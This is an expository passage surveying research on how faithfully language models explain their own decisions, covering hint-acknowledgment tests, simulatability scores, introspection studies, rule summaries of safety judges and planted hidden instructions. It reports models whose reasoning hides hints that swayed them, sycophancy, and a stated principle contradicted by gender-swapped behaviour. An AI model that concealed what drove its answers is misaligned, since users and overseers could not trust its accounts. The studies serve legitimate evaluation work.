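Suppose a model answers 200 questions correctly, and hints change 60 of its answers to the hinted ones. The acknowledgment rate counts only those 60 cases, so if the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 24 of them, the rate is 40%.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports results for recent reasoning models, including Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. It groups the hints by type. "Sycophancy", for example, is the usual term for a model's going along with a user's opinion. The table shows the acknowledgement rates according to the language model Claude Sonnet and according to an automated pipeline that searches for fixed patterns of words:

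| Type of hint | Answers influenced | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgment | Acknowledged, by the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

How often models appear to acknowledge hints depends heavily on the method of judging. Models acknowledge sycophancy hints more often than any other type when the pipeline judges the responses, but only about half the time when Sonnet does. This is probably because a chain of thought can mention the user's opinion without stating that it affected the answer. Rates also vary between models, and GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged only 16.7% of the consistency hints that influenced it.

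Many users see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) checked both for mentions of the hint in 10,506 cases where it had influenced an open-weight model's answer. Both mentioned it in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. In 55.4%, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer didn't, and the reverse happened in 0.5%. This study also searched for keywords, so it probably overstates how often the reasoning admits the hint's influence. Even so, a user who reads only the answer would miss most of the hints that the reasoning mentions.

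Hint tests count only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a model whose explanations always credited the hint would score 100%, although many of those explanations would be false. The tests also check only the influence that the researchers added, so a chain of thought that mentions the hint may still misdescribe everything else that affected the answer.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* raises another objection to hint tests. It predicts that they will stop working as models improve, because a model that ignores hints leaves nothing to measure. It quotes Anthropic's statement that the company had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The objection may well hold for the strongest models, but *Lie to Me* still found more than 10,000 answers influenced by hints.

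### The share of wrong predictions that explanations correct

The alternative proposed in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is normalised simulatability gain (NSG). A predictor sees the target model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a related one, with and without the explanation. NSG is the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanations}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

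If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 0.33. The total number of wrong predictions falls by a third, even counting any new errors the explanations cause.

The researchers turned rows from seven datasets into short descriptions with yes-or-no questions. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees who leave their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Each related question came from another row of the same dataset that differed in at most two features. For example, two patients might differ only in age. Using real rows avoids the odd combinations that edits can create, such as medically inconsistent patients. But when two features differ, a wrong prediction doesn't show which one the explanation misdescribed.

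The study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five other language models as predictors. NSG was positive for every model and ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger Qwen models had higher scores, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. Topic mattered more than size, with an average NSG of 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

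No explanation could bring the score to 100%, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. The researchers sampled two models repeatedly to find the highest score a perfect predictor could reach. This maximum was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose actual score was 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, whose actual score was 34.9%. The explanations therefore supplied less than half of the available information.

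In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, an explanation left all five predictors wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. The stated principle implies the same choice in both cases, so it can't be the whole reason. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes it less likely that GPT-5.2's change was random.

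In the income task, explanations misled predictors no more often when the related question changed a person's sex, race or age than when it didn't. They misled predictors more often when it changed the person's education. The researchers infer that models mostly struggle to describe how they use complicated evidence, and are not hiding social bias. However, a change of sex can mislead predictors only if it affects the model's answer. If it rarely does, the result is weak evidence about whether the model would report the influence of sex.

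An explanation might also improve prediction by providing information about the model other than what drove its decision. If a patient is described as a borderline case, the predictor learns that a small change could reverse the model's answer, but not which feature mattered.

The predictors were language models, so their own knowledge of medicine or income may also have affected the results, as simulators' own knowledge did in the tests by Poché and colleagues. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) reuses NSG and instructs the predictor to predict the AI's behaviour rather than answer the question itself. A similar instruction generally lowered scores in Poché and colleagues' tests, so prompt wording alone may not solve the problem.

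### What happens when people make the predictions

In January 2026, Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested people as well as language models. Twenty-eight volunteers read a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. They then saw GPT-4's explanation and predicted again. Three language models wrote some of the follow-up questions, and the researchers produced others by changing the original in a fixed way:

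| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a word ("a car" becomes "a sports car") | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82% | 84% |
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
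| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Overall, about 15 more of the 700 predictions were correct, which could easily be chance, but the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Their notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

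The language models gained far more, about 15 points for the stronger simulator and 30 for the weaker. Part of this difference may come from the scoring. The volunteers had to guess every time, but a simulator could answer that the information it had seen didn't settle the question, and the accuracy figures appear to count this as a failure. On the questions with added facts, the weaker simulator got only 40.5% right without explanations, which is worse than chance. An explanation could then raise its score just by leading it to guess. The simulators were also poor substitutes for the volunteers, making the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time.

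Simulators that saw no explanation often assumed that the model would repeat its original answer. Explanations reduced this bias, especially when the original answer was wrong. For one set of follow-up questions, the rate at which the weaker simulator repeated GPT-4's wrong answers fell by 30 percentage points.

The January study and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* both found that self-explanations help language models predict other language models, and that the size of the benefit depends heavily on the test questions. Neither study found that chains of thought worked clearly better than explanations addressed to the user. Only the January study included human predictors, and self-explanations helped them very little.

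### Training on experiments instead of human reasons

The models trained on human explanations had no examples of true statements about themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, produced such examples by running experiments on a target model and describing the results in words. They then trained a copy of the target, called the explainer, to give the results without seeing the experiments. They did this for three kinds of question.

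One task is to describe what an internal feature represents. Li and colleagues trained the explainer to produce existing descriptions of features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama-3.1-8B, given each feature's direction. The direction takes the place of a word in the prompt, as an activation does in an NLA.

Another task concerns the causal structure of the model's activations. Researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of" and replace the activation at one position with the activation from "Rome is the capital of", a technique called activation patching. The explainer must predict whether the answer changes, and if so, to what.

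The remaining question is how a hint in the input affects the model's answer. The researchers add a hint such as "The answer is B" to a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer with and without it. The explainer is given the question with the hint and predicts how the answer would change if the hint were removed. The researchers use the results of this hint test to train the explainer. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although removing the hint changed the answer in roughly half of the cases.

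To find out whether a model explains itself better than another model does, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on both targets. The table shows how often the explainer's whole statement was correct:

| Target | Question about | Qwen explains | Llama explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama | the hint | 56.7% | 63.8% |
| Qwen | a replaced activation | 64.0% | 54.1% |
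| Llama | a replaced activation | 41.7% | 48.6% |

The best explainer for each target model was a copy of that model. This can't be only because one of the two models is better at explaining, since the best explainer changes with the target. The copy's advantage is much larger for Qwen on the hint questions than anywhere else.

The explainers may rely less on the activations than the task suggests. When Li and colleagues retrained the explainer without the activation in its input, Qwen still got 59.9% of the statements about itself right, down from 64.0%. Llama scored lower than 59.9% even with the activation. Most of Qwen's success on this task must therefore come from the text and from information it already has about how it completes such sentences.

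The training clearly taught Llama more than a set of memorised feature descriptions. A language model scored each method's descriptions from 0 to 100 by comparing them with the existing ones. The trained Llama scored 76.2 on features it hadn't seen, compared with 58.5 for a method that copied the description of the most similar training feature. Without this training, Llama scored 40.1. Some of the existing descriptions were wrong. One called a feature technical and computational, although the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". The trained Llama correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts.

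### Does a model know itself better than others can?

Li and colleagues call their results evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer doesn't have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the idea as a hypothesis that a model's internal states naturally store information about its own computation, such as beliefs or intermediate plans. If this is right, a self-explanation could tell us things that no outsider's summary could. The argument from experiments to that conclusion needs four claims:

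- A model predicts or explains its own behaviour better than another model does.
- The other model had the same evidence and a fair chance to use it.
- The advantage comes from information that only the model itself has.
- That information is about what drove the decision.

The evidence is mixed on whether models have an advantage in reporting on themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that a model Binder and colleagues trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did better than a second model trained on the same behaviour. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. Later work by Song and colleagues, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, found that models predicted their own sampling temperature (which controls how random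 their outputs are) no better than they predicted another model's.

*Would this change your answer?* conflicts most directly with Li and colleagues' result. It trained Qwen3-8B and a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. Training helped, but a model trained on the other's behaviour predicted it as well as the other predicted itself. Li and colleagues used nearly the same pair of models and found an advantage of up to 25 points for self-prediction.

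The results may differ because the questions differ. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without a hint by answering the question itself, and the answer is a single letter. Llama would have to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. Predicting how a long reply to a real user would change after an edit is much harder. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports a small but consistent advantage for self-explanations over substitute explanations from another model, but it is less certain that the comparison is fair. As the paper describes it, the other model was explaining its own answer and had not studied the target. Two models can reach the same answer for different reasons, so the result shows that explanations are partly specific to the model that wrote them, but not that an observer who had watched the target answer a hundred similar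 questions would do worse.

Most of the models in that comparison had written private reasoning before their answers, which the substitute could not use in its explanation. The Gemma models had not, and their advantage was the smallest, at 1.7 points compared with 2.3 to 4.3 for the others. Some of the advantage may therefore come from access to the private reasoning, and a user who could read it would benefit in much the same way.

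Where a model does have an advantage in explaining itself, similar models may share it. In the feature-description experiment, Llama-3-8B explained the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, scoring 77.0 against 76.2. The two models have the same architecture and very similar activations. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but it reached 74.1 after the researchers trained a map to align its activations with those of Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the apparent self-knowledge is thus a shared internal format that another model can acquire.

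*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a study with a similar result, in which models predicted another model better the more they resembled it. A model predicting itself had no advantage beyond what we would expect from this resemblance. The paper concludes that models have privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but that these experiments don't show awareness of how they process information.

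*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the possibility of self-simulation, in which a model asked how it would respond computes the response and then reads off the property it was asked about. This uses the model's own weights, which an outsider doesn't have, but doesn't require any representation of how the model decides. The paper also reports that, in the experiments it examined, a simple classifier using only the vectors for the input words did as well as the models, so the information was available from the input.

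*Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models on a fixed set of explanations of their behaviour while that behaviour changed. The explanations the models then gave matched their new behaviour more closely than the training explanations did. A model that had only learned the fixed explanations would have kept describing the old behaviour, so these models must have used something else. This is the best evidence that a model's explanations can depend on how it currently works. Self-simulation could still explain the result, because a model that has changed will also compute different answers when it simulates a situation.

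Self-simulation would be useful for summarizing a decision even without any deeper self-knowledge. A model that can correctly say "without the hint, I would have answered C" has identified a driver of its answer. But in the experiments by Li and colleagues, the question already named the hint, so the explainer only had to say what would happen without it. If the invented film classifier had this training and someone asked what would happen with the clauses reversed, it might correctly say that the label would become negative. If someone asked only why the review is positive, the classifier would have to pick out the order of the clauses from everything else in the review that could have mattered.

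## From single decisions to a rule that covers many

Someone who asks why a classifier labelled one review positive usually also wants to know how it will treat other reviews. An auditor who learns that the clause after "but" decided one review's label will expect such clauses to decide the labels of others. The explanation covered only one review, but people generalize so readily that they may not notice they are doing it.

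Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy on hundreds of reviews, because it might get a single review right by guessing. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) point out in *EXSUM* that the same researchers often form beliefs about how a model works from only a handful of explanations.

A rule generalized from explanations of single decisions can fail even if every explanation is correct. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a model that decides on loans. One applicant's income may settle the decision, because the model would probably treat anyone with that income the same way, whatever their age. At another income level, the decision may also depend on age, so a rule based on income alone would fail.

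### The word "memorable"

Zhou and colleagues studied a RoBERTa-based sentiment classifier that correctly labeled a film review positive. The review called the script "still memorable" for its one-liners despite a shaky plot. They scored each word with SHAP, an attribution method that averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. "Memorable" scored 0.48 and "great" 0.37, while "for" scored −0.02. These scores suggest, but don't establish, that the classifier generally gives a lot of weight to very positive words and ignores words like "for".

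ExSum turns such a conclusion into a rule that can be checked. The rule specifies which words it applies to and the range in which their scores should fall. In this case it applies to words at least as positive as "memorable", according to ratings supplied with the dataset, and predicts scores between 0.48 and 1. Three measures describe its quality:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{coverage}&=P(\text{the rule applies to a word})\\ \text{validity}&=P(\text{score in range}\mid\text{the rule applies})\\ \text{sharpness}&=1-P(\text{a random word's score is in range})\end{aligned}$$

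Validity is the rule's accuracy. Sharpness is needed because a rule that allows almost any score will nearly always be right.

The rule about positive words covers 1.6% of all words and holds for only 3.1% of those. To make it hold 90.4% of the time, Zhou and colleagues had to extend its range of scores down to −0.01. About 71% of all words have scores in that wider range anyway, so the rule now means little more than that very positive words seldom count against a positive label. The belief about words like "for" also did poorly, with only 64% of such words scoring between −0.05 and 0.05.

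Looking at more explanations helped less than we might expect. Zhou and colleagues imitated several ways people draw conclusions from reviews that come with explanations. With ten reviews, only one of the rules they got had a validity above 80%. With 30 reviews and a separate rule for each word, they got more than 500 rules, which covered less than 60% of the words in new reviews and predicted very different scores for similar words.

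They then spent about three hours writing nine rules by hand, using 300 reviews to tune them. On 1,910 other reviews, the rules covered every word with a validity of 89.4%. However, a random score would fall in the predicted range about 74% of the time, so the improvement over chance was around 15 percentage points. The rules also describe SHAP scores rather than labels, so any errors in SHAP carry over to them. Someone who knows the rules may still be unable to predict how the classifier will label a whole review.

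### Because of these concepts, despite those

Later work summarises decisions directly. Developers increasingly use language models as judges, which evaluate texts in place of people. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) studies two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, that label prompts as harmful or harmless. One procedure, CLoVE, explains single decisions, and a second, GloVE, combines those explanations into rules.

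Suppose a user asks, "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" and the judge wrongly labels the question harmful. CLoVE explains the decision in three steps:

1. A separate language model argues for each label and condenses its arguments into short concepts, such as "distressing imagery" and "culinary context".
2. LIME, an attribution method based on perturbation, finds the words that favour each label. "Cut off" favours "harmful", while "fish" and "cooking" favour "harmless".
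3. A language model checks whether those words support each concept, and the program discards the concepts they don't support.

The resulting explanation is that the judge called the question harmful because it involved cutting off heads and distressing imagery, even though it was asked sincerely and in the context of cooking.

None of CLoVE's steps tests whether the concepts are causally sufficient to flip the outcome, although Gajcin and colleagues write that CLoVE verifies this. LIME provides evidence about the words, but the concepts come from a model that took no part in the decision, and the check establishes only that a concept fits the words. A direct test would be to remove the reference to cooking, for example, and run the judge again.

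### From a graph to a list of rules

GloVE represents the explanations as a graph. Each concept is a node, and the nodes are grouped by whether they support "harmful" or "harmless". An arrow runs from each concept in an explanation's "because" clause to each concept in its "despite" clause, so the question about fish contributes four arrows.

A graph built from hundreds of explanations would be unreadable, so GloVE repeatedly merges concepts. It finds a cluster of similar concepts within one group and asks a language model for several possible names. A program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept entails each name. GloVE chooses the name that the most concepts entail, and merges only the concepts whose probability of entailing it exceeds a threshold. It replaces them with a single node that keeps their arrows. For instance, it might merge "cutting off heads" and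 "stabbing" into "physical violence".

This check prevents names that don't fit, but it favours broad ones. Almost any concept in the "harmful" group entails "dangerous content", and the count doesn't penalise vague names. Merging can also produce combinations that no explanation contained. If one prompt involved beheading in a kitchen and another involved stabbing in a video game, the merged rule would also cover stabbing in a kitchen.

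Each remaining concept becomes a rule, such as "harmful if physical violence, despite culinary context or fictional setting". The rule applies to a prompt that contains the first concept and at least one of the concepts after "despite". It would not cover a plain request for help with violence, although that is the clearest example of a harmful prompt. Concepts without arrows become "if" rules, which could cover some of these requests.

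### How closely the rules follow the judge

Gajcin and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of prompts for which the rules and the judge give the same label. For comparison they used GELPE, an earlier method that builds a decision tree from the words that mattered in single decisions. The table shows fidelity in per cent on seven datasets:

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
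|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88 | 61 | 93 | 97 |
| BeaverTails | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| HarmBench | 98 | 34 | 97 | 99 |
| OpenAIMod | 83 | 71 | 57 | 68 |
| SafeRLHF | 84 | 56 | 70 | 61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95 | 22 | 97 | 99 |
| XSTest | 74 | 52 | 60 | 63 |

GloVE clearly does better for Granite Guardian, but GELPE has higher fidelity for LlamaGuard on five of the seven datasets. The highest figures are the least informative because they come from HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which contain only harmful requests. A single rule that labels everything harmful would agree with any competent judge on these datasets. XSTest mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and GloVE's fidelity there is only 74% and 60%.

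A second measure, the F1 score, helps detect empty agreement because it is low when the rules miss most of the prompts that the judge calls harmful. On XSTest with LlamaGuard, GELPE's F1 score was 0.08 and GloVE's was 0.66. Without the FactReasoner check, GloVE agreed with LlamaGuard on 73% of the OpenAIMod prompts but had an F1 score of zero, so it identified practically none of the prompts that LlamaGuard called harmful. The full method agreed on only 56%, but its F1 score was 0.60.

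Small differences in these results mean little, because the full method's fidelity to Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod is 74% in the comparison with and without FactReasoner, nine points lower than in the main results.

Gajcin and colleagues also reworded the prompts and found that the rules were more robust than the judges. When they surrounded OpenAIMod prompts with unrelated text, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. This robustness would be useful if the rules were replacing the judge, but it makes them a worse description of how the judge behaves. On the whole dataset, their accuracies had been within a point of each other. If that was also true of the 100 prompts in this test, the rules and the judge must have disagreed on about a third of the reworded versions.

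Finally, 18 IBM employees predicted a judge's labels for ten XSTest prompts each. Those who saw GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those who saw GELPE's 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Guessing would give 50%. Because no group worked without rules, we can't tell whether either method helped. The participants did rate GloVE's rules as more useful, which fits the earlier finding that people's ratings of an explanation don't show how well it helps them predict.

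### Recovering a rule that researchers planted

A rule can match a model's outputs and still state the wrong condition. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, tested this by giving five language models hidden instructions that depended on the topic. One instruction told the model to explain less common topics in a single sentence and very common ones in several paragraphs. Each model had first rated thousands of topics from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common or controversial they were. Sovrano then used rule-finding programs to try to recover the conditions from these ratings and from measurements of the explanations, such as length.

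Each of the 14 targets paired a condition with a property of the text that the condition affected. The top-ranked rule from RuleFit, an existing program, exactly matched 4.4 targets on average. Sovrano's program, RuleSHAP, matched 8. RuleSHAP did worst on conditions with gaps, such as an instruction that applied only to topics with a rating of 1, 3 or 5.

Sovrano also checked whether the top rules picked out the right topics, even if they stated the condition differently. RuleSHAP scored 0.76 and RuleFit 0.75, where 1 is perfect, although one program stated the planted condition nearly twice as often as the other. Exact matching counts even a slightly different threshold as a failure. But someone who wants to change the model's behaviour needs the right condition, and these topic scores don't show which program found it.

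The models may not always have followed the instructions, which would make some conditions harder to recover. Sovrano notes that the planted rules were simpler than many real ones. Even so, RuleSHAP produced 943 to 2,316 rules per model, far too many to read as a summary.

### Prose about a model's behaviour

A summary can also describe many outputs in ordinary prose. In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read another model's answers on a topic and write about ten short entries on that model's strengths and weaknesses. When Claude read all the answers at once, its summaries tended to be too general, so the researchers gave it a few at a time. Claude summarized each batch and added the summary to the report card, or merged it with the existing text if the card grew too long.

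In its card for Llama-3-8B, Claude noted that the model struggled with combinatorics. On a later test question, which Claude had not seen when it wrote the card, Llama had to count the ways to choose three playing cards of different suits. It answered 1,716 instead of 8,788. A reader of Claude's card would have expected a mistake, though not this particular one, and the card does not explain why Llama made it.

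To test whether the cards were specific, Yang and colleagues gave a language model two cards and two sets of three answers, and asked it to match them. They used nine models and 8,640 trials per topic. A baseline knew only which of the two models had done better on the topic as a whole, and assigned the better set of answers to that model. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the topics:

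| Topic | Report cards | A few sample answers | Overall score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 75 | 71 | 72 |
| High-school physics | 73 | 59 | 70 |
| High-school biology | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Willingness to accept a less helpful, harmless and honest objective | 74 | 90 | 56 |

On the seven academic topics, the cards were never more than three points better than the overall score, so their detailed entries added little beyond a general statement such as "this model is better at physics". The entries added much more on questions about the models' attitudes. Sample answers worked even better on those questions, but partly because models have recognisable phrases. When the researchers removed such clues, the cards worked better than the sample answers.

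Yang and colleagues call a card faithful if a judge that compares models by their cards ranks them in a similar order to a ranking based on their actual answers. This is weaker than faithfulness to what drives a decision, because a card could give a model the right rank by being generally favourable, even if each specific claim in it were wrong. In a separate test, 18 volunteers rated the cards above 4 out of 5 on average for relevance, informativeness and clarity.

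*Position* (2026) calls such summaries property descriptions because they state what many instances have in common, whereas a counterfactual explanation compares two nearly identical inputs. The two can be used together. *BehaviorBox* (2025) automatically searches for fine-grained differences in performance between language models and treats its findings as hypotheses for other methods to test. A report card's entry on combinatorics could also serve as a hypothesis.

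### A short rule with exceptions or a long list

Suppose the developer of the invented film classifier writes three summaries of how it treats the word "but" and tests them on 1,000 new reviews, 300 of which contain the word:

| Summary | Reviews covered | Labels predicted correctly | Accuracy where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label follows the opinion after "but" | 300 | 246 | 82% |
| The same, except in reviews of more than ten sentences and in phrases like "nothing but" | 220 | 209 | 95% |
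| 140 rules, such as "positive if 'superb' comes within four words after 'but'" | 180 | 158 | 88% |

The exceptions exclude 80 reviews from the rule. The simple rule was right about only 37 of these, which is slightly worse than guessing, so leaving them out loses almost no useful predictions.

The long list was right about every review the developer used to write it, but not about every new one. Some of its rules were based on coincidences in the original reviews, and it didn't apply to reviews with words the developer hadn't seen. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem with their 500 word-level rules. A long list isn't always worse, because a model's behaviour may be that complicated, but only a test on new inputs can show whether the extra rules are worth having.

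Another option is to keep all the detail and let people search it. The automated investigator in *Would this change your answer?* produced thousands of explanations, more than anyone could read. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) addresses this problem for image classifiers. It uses a language model to translate questions such as "What percentage of bedroom images contain both a bed and a wall?" into database queries over stored explanations. On 500 test questions, one version returned the right result 95.2% of the time. That figure measures how well it searches the explanations, so a wrong explanation in the database will still produce a wrong answer.

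### What a reader can conclude about a new input

If the rule with exceptions applies to a new review, a reader can expect its prediction to be right about 95% of the time, provided that the review resembles those in the test. With 220 test cases, the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy runs from about 91% to 97%. If the developer had tested the rule on only 20 reviews and it had been right on 19, the interval would run from about 76% to 99%. If the rule doesn't apply to the new review, neither does the accuracy figure, and the reader has to guess in some other way.

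With coverage $\kappa$, accuracy $\nu$ and a success rate of $g$ for her own guesses, she can expect to be right on this share of all reviews:

$$\kappa\nu+(1-\kappa)g$$

If she guesses correctly 75% of the time, the rule with exceptions gives her an overall accuracy of 0.22 × 0.95 + 0.78 × 0.75, or about 79%. The simple rule gives about 77%, even though it covers more reviews. Both are close to the 75% she would get by guessing every time, because most reviews don't contain "but". A summary can therefore be very accurate on the cases it covers and still be little help in predicting the model's decisions overall.

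The 95% is also an average, which may be less relevant if the reader knows more about the new review. Suppose 25 of the 220 reviews have a "not" after the "but", as in "but the acting is not superb", and the rule is wrong about 10 of them. It is then right about 60% of such reviews and more than 99% of the others. If the new review has a "not" in that position, 60% is the better estimate. The average can mislead in the same way for disputed decisions, which are often unusual cases. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* adds that a rule based on sparse data can miss interactions that appear only when researchers have observed a large part of the possible inputs.

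Even a correct prediction doesn't prove that the clause after "but" drove the label on the new review, because reviewers often put their overall verdict there. To check, the reader would have to swap the clauses and run the classifier again.
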